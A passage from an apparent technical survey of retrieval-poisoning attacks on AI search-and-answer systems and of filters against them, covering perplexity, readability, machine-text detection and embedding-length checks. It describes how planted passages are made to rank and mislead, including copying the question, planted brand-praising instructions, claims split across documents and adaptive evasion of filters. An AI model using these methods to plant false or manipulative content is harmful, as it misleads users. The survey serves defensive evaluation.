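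### Results for BEAST

The two later versions test the filter on passages from BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024 as a fast way to attack chatbots. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to retrieval. BEAST also generates text from left to right and keeps the best drafts, so its text tends to have low perplexity. One BEAST passage about Netflix reads, "Can Netflix Netflix be watched for Netflix prices?"

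For these tests, Zhang and colleagues used only GPT-4o to rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5, and they compared filtering by that rating with filtering by perplexity. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they set each filter to catch 80% of the planted passages and counted how many legitimate documents it also rejected. In the version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, they fixed the cut-offs in advance and counted how many planted passages each filter caught.

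| Version | Measure | Filter | BEAST passages | Passages optimized for readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Legitimate documents rejected (lower is better) | Readability | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| March 2025 | Legitimate documents rejected (lower is better) | Perplexity | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| March 2026 | Planted passages caught (higher is better) | Readability | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| March 2026 | Planted passages caught (higher is better) | Perplexity | 40.0% | 13.3% |

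The readability filter does better against BEAST in both versions, but each comparison has a weakness. The four percentages from 2025 are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests Zhang and colleagues tested only about 30 legitimate documents. If so, 0.0% and 13.3% differ by only four documents, which could be chance. A filter that wrongly rejects 9.5% of legitimate documents would still reject none in a sample of 30 about one time in twenty.

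The 2026 comparison allowed the filters different false positive rates. The readability filter rejected passages that scored below 2, as about 3% of MS MARCO documents do. The perplexity filter, now using Qwen3-8B, rejected only those above the 99th percentile, or about 1%. A threshold at the 97th percentile would have been a fairer match and might have caught more than 40.0% of the BEAST passages.

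Zhang and colleagues do not state how many planted passages the 2026 percentages are based on. Their attack makes three passages for each of ten trigger words. Out of 30 passages, 13.3% would be 4 and 40.0% would be 12, but no whole number gives 81.8%, so at least some of the figures must come from a sample of a different size.

The readability filter's advantage over BEAST is still credible, because the 2024 results point the same way and BEAST's passages are plainly nonsense. But the filter cannot keep that advantage when attackers respond, because they can add any score a judge produces to their search as another goal. When they added readability, the 2026 filter caught none of their passages, which ranked nearly as well as BEAST's. On Contriever, the top-10 rate was 67% for BEAST and 61% for the readable passages, and on a newer encoder, GTE-Qwen2, it was 41% for both.

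The perplexity filter did better than the readability filter against the readable passages in both versions. In 2025, the readability filter had to reject 63.3% of legitimate documents to catch 80% of those passages, not far from the 80% that a random filter would reject. A defender who adds a readability filter should therefore keep the perplexity filter. The two together would reject at most about 4% of legitimate documents with the 2026 cut-offs.

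Zhang and colleagues also tried a detector based on burstiness, a measure of how much perplexity varies within a text, and report that it caught almost nothing. RAGuard did better with a similar idea, but it was tested on texts that were only partly fluent, while a language model proposed all the generated wording in Zhang and colleagues' texts.

Each planted passage in the trigger-word attack opens with an instruction telling the AI system to praise or disparage a brand, followed by the generated text. A person would notice that the instruction looks out of place in a web page about Xbox, but checking only for readability would not flag the instruction, because it is easy to read.

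### Readability in newer attacks

Some evaluations use "readability" in an older sense, to mean how difficult the vocabulary and sentences are. The Dale-Chall formula, for instance, combines average sentence length with the share of words not on a list of about 3,000 familiar ones. A higher score means harder text. Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't measure whether a text makes sense.

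The Dale-Chall score reacts to the word fragments that token substitution produces. *VerTox* (September 2026), a paper on attacks that use a trained text generator, reports an average score of 11.7 for genuine documents and 12.0 for its own generated documents. Passages from HotFlip, which substitutes tokens, scored 7.0 points above the genuine average. The paper concludes that simple readability filters may expose token-level changes but are less effective against fluent generated text. The near-equal scores show that the generator's vocabulary and sentence lengths look normal, but not that its text makes sense.

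Attackers can also screen their own texts. *CamoDocs* (August 2026) uses a language model to write supporting documents for false answers, then filters them for coherence. The paper describes its example documents as having "only limited readability degradation". This is the attackers' own description, but it shows how the starting point has changed since 2024. A language model asked for a supporting document normally writes coherent text from the start, while a search that builds a passage word by word has to be steered towards coherence.

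### How people rate the texts

The readability filter uses a language model in place of a human reader, so its value depends partly on whether the two agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with texts generated from 20 prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary user instructions. They steered each text towards one of seven levels of the readability score used in their search, then had GPT-4o and three student volunteers rate the texts from 0 to 5. The students did not see the scores.

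Both GPT-4o's and the students' ratings rose with the score, but the students rated the texts as more readable at every level. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-4o's average ratings were 0.30, 1.70 and 3.55, while the students' were 1.55, 3.32 and 4.22. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, because the students were told to ignore whether a text was complete and the filter's question to GPT-4o contains no such instruction.

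The difference matters for a filter that rejects passages scored below 2. GPT-4o's average score for middle-level texts would fall below that cut-off, but the students found these texts moderately easy to read. The filter might therefore reject a passage as unreadable when a person would not find it odd. However, the study is a limited guide to poisoned collections because it had only three raters, who never saw the planted passages.

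*SilentRetrieval* (May 2026) describes a larger study that did use planted passages. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents for fluency, coherence, factual plausibility and overall suspiciousness, scoring each separately. The documents were split evenly among four groups of 150: genuine ones, ones made with the method of Zhong and colleagues, ones from *PoisonedRAG* and ones from the paper's own attack. Plausibility meant that a passage sounded factual, whether or not its claim was true.

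According to the paper, the study can detect large differences in how often readers flag documents but cannot prove that planted and genuine documents are indistinguishable. A rough calculation supports the second point. If readers flagged 10% of genuine documents and 15% of planted ones, a comparison of 150 documents of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

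## False passages written in ordinary prose

An attacker who knows what a user will ask can write a false answer in normal prose and plant it, without having to search for wording that ranks. The passage ranks because it is about what the user asked, and a perplexity filter doesn't flag it because its wording is ordinary.

False passages in ordinary prose reach retrieval systems even without an attack. *CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows posts that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 retrieved from the social network X. One claimed that 5G activates "nanopathogens" in people, and its writer was probably not trying to match an embedding.

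A false statement hardly changes a passage's perplexity, even if the reference model has learned the correct fact. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens gives the year in which *The Magic Flute* premiered, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right year and 0.001 to a wrong one. Using the wrong year multiplies the perplexity by $500^{1/100}$, an increase of about 6%. If the model hasn't learned when the opera premiered, it assigns the two years similar probabilities, and the perplexity stays about the same.

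### One question, one false answer

The black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* needs no access to the retriever. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, has a language model write a short passage that supports the wrong answer, and puts the question in front of the passage. In Sui and colleagues' experiments, the attacker plants five such passages for each question.

Copying the question into a planted passage can greatly improve its ranking. On MS MARCO, only 18.8% of the passages reached the top five as first written, apparently without the question. In the full attack, planted passages filled 80.4% of the top-five places. Sui and colleagues made the test hard by choosing the 50 factual questions whose genuine passages matched them most closely. On randomly chosen questions, every attack did so well that they could not tell the methods apart.

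The attack can also fail because of the language model that writes the passage. When Sui and colleagues gave the passages directly to the answering model, skipping retrieval, the attack still failed for 32% of questions. The writing model refused to produce misleading text for 10% of questions, and for another 18% it added a warning that the information was inaccurate. A human author would avoid both problems. The answering model relied on knowledge from its training in only the other 4%.

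False passages in plain prose often lead the model to give the attacker's answer once they are retrieved. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the answering model. Black-box PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 73.8% of questions. The method from *Adversarial Decoding*, which searches for fluent text that ranks highly, did so for 49.0%, although the retriever returned its passages just as reliably. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to weaker misleading content. GASLITE had the highest success rate, at 87.2%.

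### Perplexity of the plain passages

Sui and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2. The table gives averages for black-box PoisonedRAG, white-box PoisonedRAG (which uses an optimizer), and their own attack, CtrlRAG. In the "subjective" column, the planted text is an instruction to the system to answer negatively, rather than a false claim.

| Attack | MS MARCO, subjective | MS MARCO, factual | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
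|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 75 | 46 | 53 | 35 |
| CtrlRAG | 255 | 267 | 134 | 221 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 460 | 1,170 | 598 | 473 |

The paper summarizes the first two rows as 55 ± 20 and 200.5 ± 66.5. Here 55 and 200.5 are the midpoints of the ranges, while the averages of the four values are about 52 and 219.

CtrlRAG also starts with a passage written by a language model, then replaces words to raise the passage's rank, guided only by the sources that the system displays with its answers. BERT suggests each replacement based on the original surrounding words, so adjacent replacements may not fit together. This could explain why CtrlRAG's passages have about four times the perplexity of those from black-box PoisonedRAG.

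Sui and colleagues then applied a perplexity filter to the factual MS MARCO questions, with GPT-4o writing the answers. They set the threshold at 346, the highest perplexity among the clean passages that best matched the questions. The success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG fell from 52% to 16%, and that of CtrlRAG from 90% to 68%. Black-box PoisonedRAG fell only from 60% to 56%, a difference of two questions out of 50. A much stricter threshold would have helped little, because even 96, the threshold for the subjective questions, is twice the average of 46.

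In this test, the optimizer made PoisonedRAG easier to detect and slightly less effective. Chen and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded more often with the optimizer (84.2%) than without it (73.8%), so the optimizer's effect on success seems to depend on the set-up.

### From one question to many

A passage written for one question may also work on other wordings of it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question ten times, let the attackers use five of the versions, and tested the attacks on the other five. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 72.9% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as on the original questions.

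By contrast, Sui and colleagues found that the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG dropped from 60% to 20% when GPT-4o reworded the user's question before retrieval. The planted passages faced strong competition from genuine ones, so a small loss of similarity could push them out of the top five. The attackers in the other experiment also had five wordings to work with, which may have helped them.

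A whole topic is much harder to cover. Mortgage questions concern rates, deposits, deadlines and many other things, and a passage that answers one of them is not especially close to the rest. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, even fluent summaries of genuine passages on the topic reached the top ten for only 2% of unseen mortgage queries. A broad class of questions also has no single false answer that an attacker could promote. An attacker can write separate passages for each question, but at five per question, a thousand questions require 5,000 passages.

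Passages in plain prose also rank well only when they compete with ordinary documents. Chen and colleagues ran contests in which several attackers planted different false answers to the same question. Black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 7.6%, mostly because rival passages displaced its own from the results, while GASLITE's was 57.7%. A perplexity filter might therefore help attackers who write plain prose by removing rival passages such as GASLITE's gibberish, although the contests did not test this.

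### Soft failures

An attack can also produce an answer that contains no false facts but is useless. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, from April 2026, calls this a soft failure. For example, a user who asks about the origin of "Hotel California" gets a long discussion of the song and a statement that sources disagree, but no definite answer. Users are likely to blame gaps in the collection.

The planted document consists of a copy of the question, a few sentences on the topic and a reason for doubt, such as an invented conflict between sources. The chat model GPT-4.1 mini writes several versions and rates how useful the resulting answers are. The search then repeatedly rewrites the versions that come closest to causing a soft failure. With Contriever and Llama-2-7B, the attack produced soft failures for 96.7% of the Natural Questions queries tested. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the rate was 52.9%.

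Being on topic is often enough to get the document retrieved. On HotpotQA with the retriever GTR-base, the complete document ranked in the top five for 98.7% of questions and first for 94.9%. Without the copied question and the sentences that follow it, the remaining text still ranked in the top five for 68.5%, but first for only 30.2%. According to the paper, a document written for one question often works on three to five related ones.

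The search has no term for fluency, so any unusual perplexity could only come from how the language model writes. The paper measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B on 236 to 275 adversarial documents and nearly 500 clean passages per dataset. The last column of the table is one minus the reported AUC, which is the AUC of a filter that rejects low perplexity instead of high.

| Dataset | Clean average | Adversarial average | AUC, rejecting high values | AUC, rejecting low values |
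|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 | 0.803 |

The average perplexities are misleading. On Natural Questions, the clean average is more than twice the adversarial average, yet an adversarial document has the higher perplexity in 54.8% of pairs. The adversarial values cluster around 12, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so more than half of the clean passages must be below about 12. A few very high values raise the clean average to 29.0. On HotpotQA, the averages are almost equal, but roughly three quarters of the clean passages have lower perplexity than a typical adversarial document.

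The average perplexity of the adversarial documents varies little between datasets, from 11.4 to 13.1, so the large differences in AUC come mainly from the clean text. The clean passages in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are from Wikipedia, which was probably in Llama-2's training data and is therefore easy for it to predict. The planted documents have slightly higher perplexity than these passages, but unusually low perplexity compared with FiQA's financial answers.

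*Beyond Explicit Refusals* instead attributes the FiQA result to its search, which it says produces unusually coherent text. But the search rewards only bad answers, so the coherence more likely comes from the way GPT-4.1 mini writes.

### Rejecting text that is too predictable

The adversarial document has the higher perplexity in only 19.7% of FiQA pairs, so a filter that rejects low-perplexity documents would do fairly well there, as it would on the malicious passages in *ADMIT*.

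It is hard to know whether the filter should flag low or high perplexity. The same rule would do worse than chance on Natural Questions and much worse on HotpotQA. A defender could have a chat model write passages on the collection's subjects and check whether they have lower perplexity than the genuine ones, but this comparison would fail against an attacker who writes differently. For instance, CtrlRAG's word replacements leave a text much less predictable than the plain prose of black-box PoisonedRAG.

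*Beyond Explicit Refusals* objects that rejecting passages with low perplexity would "penalize the most reliable legitimate passages". This objection makes claims about both how many passages the filter would reject and how reliable they are.

The FiQA figures support the claim about numbers. Flagging every document with a perplexity below 11.4, the average for the adversarial documents, would catch about half of them. Because the adversarial documents cluster tightly around that average, 19.7% is also a fair estimate of the share of clean passages that would be flagged. Losing a fifth of the clean passages to catch half of the adversarial ones is a poor tradeoff, especially since the retriever had returned these clean passages for the test questions and many of them were probably relevant.

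There is much less evidence for the claim about quality. The paper includes no reliability ratings for clean passages, and stock legal wording and confidently stated errors can also have low perplexity. To test the claim, people would need to check the accuracy of passages on both sides of the threshold.

### Detecting machine-written text

A more direct approach is to look for signs that a language model wrote the passage, since language models write the planted text in black-box PoisonedRAG and the soft-failure attack. However, such a detector could also flag honest passages, because people use language models to write those too. Sui and colleagues, for example, acknowledge using ChatGPT to revise parts of their paper.

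Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written passages and 1% of human-written ones. If people wrote all the legitimate passages, its false-positive rate is 1%. If a language model wrote 40% of them, the rate is

$$0.4\times 0.9 + 0.6\times 0.01 = 0.366$$

or about 37%, even though the detector works exactly as well as before.

A perfect detector would not solve this. Let $m$ be the share of legitimate passages that a language model wrote, and suppose that the attacker's passages are all machine-written too. The detector ranks a planted passage above every human-written one but has no basis for ranking it above a legitimate machine-written one, so it wins half of those comparisons by chance. Its AUC is then

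$$(1-m) + \frac{m}{2} = 1-\frac{m}{2}$$

which is 0.8 when $m$ is 0.4 and 0.5 when language models wrote everything. If the attacker writes the passage by hand, the detector will miss it whatever the value of $m$.

Tests on the usual datasets would make such detectors look better than this. MS MARCO dates from 2016, HotpotQA and FiQA from 2018, and Natural Questions from 2019. Their clean passages almost all predate the spread of chat models, so $m$ is close to zero. The FiQA result has the same problem, because a current collection of financial advice would probably include legitimate answers as smooth as the planted ones. A detector is more promising for a collection that should contain no machine-written text, such as an archive of old court judgments.

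### Spreading a claim over several passages

All the attacks above put the whole message in each passage. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, September 2026) divides it among five short documents, written by a language model in a neutral reference style. By default, about 80% of each document is ordinary text on the subject, which leaves 19 to 29 words out of 120 for the false claim. One document makes the claim seem plausible through its choice of context, another presents it as established background, and another states it briefly.

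Suppose the attacker wants a system to answer that *The Magic Flute* premiered in Prague. One passage describes how warmly Prague received Mozart's operas. Another mentions that one of his operas premiered there in September 1791, the same month as *The Magic Flute*. Both are true (the opera in the second passage is *La clemenza di Tito*). A third passage refers to "the Prague premiere" of *The Magic Flute*. A language model that reads all three may well answer "Prague". But a filter that scores passages one at a time would find little unusual in any of them, and even a fact-checker would object only to the third.

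Pereira and colleagues tested the attack in 108 configurations, combining two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases and two answering models. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each choice. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points on average, as expected if the passages work together. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout to write the answers raised it by 8.8 points, because that model abstained less and followed the planted text more.

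Adding a second database, a copy of the first without the planted documents, lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points. Poisoning the second database as well then raised the rate by 11.0 points, leaving it about 2.6 points higher than with one poisoned database alone. The small difference makes sense because duplicating the poisoned database leaves the ratio of planted to genuine text unchanged.

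The paper also reports that these documents are harder to spot than those of an earlier, more direct attack. It measures this with a visibility score, which gives each sentence up to 100 points for signs of poisoning, including 45 for stating the false answer. The new attack is designed to state that answer less often, which partly explains its lower score. The score can't serve as a filter, because computing it requires knowing the attacker's false answer in advance.

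## False alarms when a whole collection is screened

A filter that misses some planted passages is still useful if most of the passages it flags are planted. This is hard to achieve in a large collection, where nearly every passage is legitimate and even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

Take a collection of 8 million passages, a little smaller than MS MARCO, of which ten are poisoned. A filter that catches 80% of poisoned passages at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 8 poisoned passages and about 80,000 legitimate ones, so only one flag in 10,000 is right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the collection is poisoned, and the filter has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of its flags that are right is

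$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, this reaches one half only if $f$ is about as small as $t\pi$. Here $t\pi$ is 0.8 × 10 / 8,000,000, or one in a million. When Zhang and colleagues set a perplexity filter to catch 80% of their fluent passages, it also rejected at least 13% of legitimate ones. At that rate, it would reject over a million legitimate passages in this collection.

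Larger attacks are easier to find. If the attacker plants 5,000 passages to cover a thousand questions, the same filter catches 4,000 of them, and one in 21 flagged passages is poisoned.

Filtering only the retrieved texts also changes the share of screened texts that are poisoned. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of RAGuard, the attacker plants five texts for each target query and the system retrieves 15, so up to a third of the screened texts are poisoned. At the error rates reported for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, about 94% of the flags would then be correct. But most queries in real use are not targets. Without an attack, RAGuard rejected 4.3% of the clean texts on that dataset. At that rate, if one query in 10,000 is a target, the system wrongly rejects about 6,450 texts for every five poisoned ones it catches, so only about one flag in 1,300 is correct.

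These false alarms may do little harm if other retrieved texts contain the answer. With no attack, a whole-text perplexity filter rejected 13.7% to 21.7% of retrieved texts on the five datasets, yet the system still answered at least 99% of the test questions correctly, presumably because the remaining texts did. The test used only 100 factual questions per dataset, though. If only one page lists the dimensions of a machine part, the system can't retrieve them once the filter rejects that page.

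### What accuracy and AUC hide

Many evaluations use about as many poisoned texts as clean ones. On 100 of each, the filter above would flag 80 poisoned texts and one clean one, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Its accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, would be 89.5%. Accuracy is no more informative at realistic proportions, because a filter that flags nothing classifies 99.9999% of the 8 million passages correctly.

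The AUC compares one poisoned passage with one legitimate passage at a time, so it doesn't account for how rare poisoned passages are. Suppose 1% of legitimate passages, mostly tables and code, have higher perplexity than every poisoned passage, and the other 99% have lower perplexity. The AUC is 0.99, but the filter has to flag 80,000 legitimate passages before it catches the first poisoned one. Now suppose another filter scores 90% of poisoned passages above all legitimate text and separates the other 10% from legitimate text no better than chance. Its AUC is only 0.95, but it can catch 90% of poisoned passages without a false alarm.

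Screening a large collection requires a false-positive rate close to zero, and the AUC gives almost no weight to that end of the ROC curve. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports a milder form of this problem on HotpotQA, where the AUC was 0.760 but practical thresholds gave high false-positive rates.

### Legitimate text with high perplexity

Some kinds of legitimate text are overrepresented at that end of the curve, such as tables, especially scanned ones. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the cleaning of text from 983,003 scanned books, mentions a business manual with a multiplication table on almost every page. The recognition software put each cell on its own line, leaving long columns of numbers and misread fractions. The project left out one book, an 1887 index of Dutch court decisions, because it is a single large table that the software had read badly.

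Scanning also damages ordinary prose. Printers split words at the ends of lines, and the recognized text keeps the pieces, such as "informa-" and "tion". The project removed 2.3 billion of these hyphens, an average of 4.9 per page in English books and 11.3 in Latin ones. Unrepaired text contains word fragments much like those that token substitution produces. An operator can therefore avoid some false alarms by rejoining split words before computing perplexity.

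The largest measurements of what a perplexity filter removes come from language model developers, who often discard the worst-scoring part of a web crawl before training, on the theory that improbable text is poor text. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues examined how ten such filters affected pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's description of itself to find out who had made it. One filter computed perplexity with a simple model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the previous four.

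When Lucy and colleagues removed the tenth of pages with the highest perplexity, they lost 24% of the pages from women's fashion sites, 23% of those from online stores and 20% of those from furniture and jewelry sites. When they kept only the tenth with the lowest perplexity, 24% of the pages from legal sites remained. They read random pages from heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications, probably from pages that had relied on pictures.

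This pattern is a problem for defenders because brands are a natural target for poisoning. When a filter drops genuine pages about a product, any planted passage that gets through has fewer pages to compete with.

Perplexity filters can also remove code. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) compared language models trained on differently filtered versions of a mostly English dataset that contained a little code. Perplexity filtering improved the overall score but led to very low scores on symbolic problems, where the model trained on unfiltered data did best. The paper attributes this to the filter having removed the code.

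Dialect and informal writing are harder to assess. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied 16 filters, some of them based on perplexity, to web texts that a classifier had labeled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. On average, 13 of the filters gave lower scores to the African American texts. (Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising, since Wikipedia is written mostly in mainstream English.)

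Possible errors in the dialect labels weaken this result. In a different web dataset, native speakers checked texts that the same classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language, and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the mislabeled texts contained lists of search terms and artists' names, which a filter might reject in any dialect. The African American texts in the filter test were also about a third shorter. Filters that don't use perplexity can have the same problem. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

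Perplexity filters may also wrongly flag documents in languages with little training text. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), five outlying languages tended to have both smaller collections of text and higher perplexity, though size and perplexity were only weakly linked among the remaining languages.

The reference model's training data affects all of these groups. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models predict text from 546 domains of English and code. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, predicted many of those domains unusually badly. A defender could train a reference model on the collection itself, but that works less well for scanned archives. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (Todorov and Colavizza, 2022) found that models trained on text recognized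 from scans differed more from models trained on clean text as the quality of the recognized text fell.

### A threshold for each source

An operator can instead keep one reference model and give each source its own threshold. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-English language model whose developers set perplexity limits by hand for each scanned collection when they cleaned the training data.

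Separate thresholds spread the false alarms more fairly but do not reduce their number. Suppose 400,000 of the 8 million passages are tables or code and the rest are prose. A single threshold at the 99th percentile flags 80,000 passages, and 72,000 of them might be tables or code. The filter would then flag 18% of the tables and code but only 0.1% of the prose. With a separate 99th-percentile threshold for each group, it flags 4,000 passages of tables or code and 76,000 of prose, which is still 80,000. The threshold for prose is now lower, though, so the filter catches milder gibberish there.

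Tables and code get a higher perplexity threshold. If the operator's software sorts passages by appearance, an attacker can format gibberish as a table to get the higher threshold. Sorting by origin is safer, because someone who can post only to a forum cannot get the threshold meant for a parts catalog.

Different languages need separate thresholds too, partly because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others. *Institutional Books* uses bits per byte instead of perplexity for this reason. This measure divides a text's total negative log-probability, in bits, by its length in bytes, so the number of tokens no longer matters. Languages are still not fully comparable, because a Russian letter usually takes two bytes and an English letter takes one.

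### Reviewing or demoting flagged passages

A false alarm does less harm if the operator does not delete flagged passages. The operator could have people read them, but at a minute each, reading 80,000 passages to find eight poisoned ones would take 1,333 hours, or about eight months of full-time work.

Reviewing only new text is more practical. If 10,000 passages arrive each day, the filter flags about 100, which takes under two hours to read. But if poisoned passages are as rare in new text as in the rest of the collection, the reviewer would find one every 100 days, after reading 10,000 flagged passages, and it would be hard to stay alert for that long. An operator can shorten the list by holding back flagged passages and reviewing each one only when it would first appear in a user's results, since a planted passage that nobody retrieves does no harm.

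Another option is to rank flagged passages lower instead of deleting them. In the earlier E5 example, the gibberish passage had a similarity of 0.976 to the query, and the best two genuine passages had 0.905 and 0.889. Subtracting 0.08 from the score of every flagged passage would move the gibberish to second place. Now suppose the filter wrongly flags the only page that lists a certain part number. If that page's similarity is 0.90 and the next page's is 0.75, the penalty lowers its score to 0.82 and it stays in first place.

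Demotion protects a language model less well than it protects people who read only the top search result, because the model receives several passages at once. To keep a planted passage out of the prompt, the penalty has to exceed the passage's lead over the one that would replace it. That lead can be large, because few questions have many good sources. Cheng and colleagues found that most of their Natural Questions queries had no more than five relevant clean texts.

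### Two filters in sequence

A second filter can check the passages that the first one flags, so the operator can run a compute-intensive filter, such as a chat model that rates readability, on about 80,000 passages instead of 8 million. The two filters together cannot catch more poisoned passages than the first alone, because the second never receives the ones the first misses.

Suppose each filter catches 80% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and the operator rejects a passage only if both flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, together they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of poisoned passages and wrongly flag 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of legitimate ones, which reduces the false alarms from 80,000 to 800.

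Errors are rarely independent, though, since a badly scanned table is both improbable and hard to read. If the two filters' decisions on legitimate passages have a correlation $r$, the share that both flag is

$$f_1 f_2 + r\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their false-positive rates. A correlation of just 0.1 raises this share from 0.01% to 0.109%, which means 8,720 false alarms instead of 800. The table applies the same formula to poisoned passages and also covers an operator who rejects whatever either filter flags.

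| Passages rejected | Correlation | Poisoned, out of 10 | Legitimate, out of 8 million | Rejections per poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one filter alone | none | 8.0 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by both | 0 | 6.4 | 800 | 126 |
| Flagged by both | 0.1 | 6.6 | 8,720 | 1,330 |
| Flagged by either | 0 | 9.6 | 159,200 | 16,600 |
| Flagged by either | 0.1 | 9.4 | 151,280 | 16,000 |

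When both filters must agree, the correlation has a large effect on the number of false alarms. Independent filters would very rarely flag the same clean passage by chance, so even a few false alarms with a shared cause outnumber the coincidental ones. The correlation hardly affects the number of poisoned passages caught.

Real filters may well be more closely related than this. Lucy and colleagues compared the average scores that filters gave to 50 topics. The rank correlation between Wikipedia perplexity and a tool that checks whether a page is in English was 0.86, although the two were built for different purposes. Perplexity correlated less (0.38) with a quality classifier trained on Wikipedia. Topic averages usually correlate more strongly than scores for individual pages, but these results show that different filters tend to reject the same kinds of text.

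Requiring both filters to flag a passage also fails if the attacker can evade either one. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the readability filter caught none of the passages optimized for readability, so requiring agreement would have missed them all, including the few that the perplexity filter caught.

RAGuard rejects a text if any of its three rules flags it. In their security proof, Cheng and colleagues assume that the rules miss poisoned texts independently, so they bound the share that survives by multiplying the three miss rates. But two of the rules use the same pair of chunk scores, so a text that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other, and the true share can exceed the product. The proof also uses the share of poisoned texts in the whole database, about one in 5,000 on Natural Questions, but it should use the share among retrieved texts, which can be a third.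 Even if one accepts these steps, the formula never guarantees an answer accuracy above about 3% when the system passes five texts to the language model, whereas RAGuard achieved 97% or more in the experiments.

### What a test should report

To account for how rare poisoned passages are, a tester can measure the two error rates on separate samples and put them into the formula above with a plausible value of $\pi$, instead of planting ten poisoned passages among 8 million. About 60 poisoned passages are enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points.

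The legitimate sample has to be far larger. If a filter flags none of $n$ legitimate passages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million legitimate passages with no false alarms. MS MARCO is big enough, and the test needs no human labels if the tester can assume that the collection is clean.

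The legitimate passages should come from the collection that the filter will screen, and results should be reported for each source and language. Even a small change to a collection can change the rejection rate. Cheng and colleagues extended MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million entries, with 5,000 more that a language model made by rewriting some of its texts. Without an attack, the whole-text perplexity filter rejected 20.5% of the texts retrieved from the original collection and 13.7% of those retrieved from the extended one. This is probably because the rewritten texts were on the subjects of the test questions, so the system retrieved many of them.

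To compare filters, the tester should set each one to the same detection rate, choosing the threshold on one set of passages and measuring false positives on another. The filter with the fewest false positives at one detection rate, such as 80%, may not have the fewest at another, so results at 50% and 95% would help as well.

A detection rate applies only to the attack it was measured on, so a test should include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the filter and includes its score in the search for passages. The tester should report how many of the resulting passages the filter catches and how much lower they rank, because passing the filter doesn't help an attacker if the passages must drop out of the top ten to do so. The readability filter of Zhang and colleagues caught most of BEAST's passages, so it would have looked strong without such a test.

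## Signals other than wording

An attacker who writes fluent text can get past a test of wording, but the passage still has to enter the collection from somewhere, outrank genuine passages and influence whoever reads it. Each step can leave traces unrelated to wording. An operator can look for some of them when a passage arrives, others when a user searches, and the rest only after the language model has read the retrieved passages. The later checks can use more information, but the operator has to run them for every query.

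### Vector length

A dot-product score is the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings, so an attacker can raise it by making the passage's embedding longer, without moving its direction any closer to the query's.

On some retrievers, GASLITE raises a passage's score partly by making its embedding longer. In the single-query tests on Contriever, a toxic message followed by a copy of the query averaged a score of 1.41, while the same message with GASLITE's suffix averaged 3.45. If the embeddings were equally long, this gap would require the copied-query passages to have a cosine similarity to the query of about 0.41 or less, which seems low for text that contains the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the optimized passages had much longer embeddings than ordinary ones, and that GASLITE did best on the models where the embeddings grew longest.

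One defense, based on an observation by Zhong and colleagues, rejects any passage whose embedding has a larger norm than that of every legitimate passage. The operator has already computed the embeddings, so the test adds almost no computation.

Suppose a query's embedding has length 1 and the tenth-best genuine passage scores 1.2. A planted passage with an embedding of length 4 needs a cosine of only 0.3 to match that score. If the filter limits the length to 2, the passage needs a cosine of 0.6. An attacker can achieve this fairly easily for a single query, but it is much harder for a topic because the same embedding has to point towards many different queries.

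Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the length filter on Contriever-MS with ten passages per topic. Without a filter, ordinary GASLITE passages reached the top ten for an average of 99.9% of queries, but the length filter caught them. Ben-Tov and Sharif then adapted the attack by subtracting a length penalty from the score it maximizes. After filtering, this version reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for older attacks. It lost about nine tenths of the original attack's success, while the variants adapted to the perplexity filter kept most of it.

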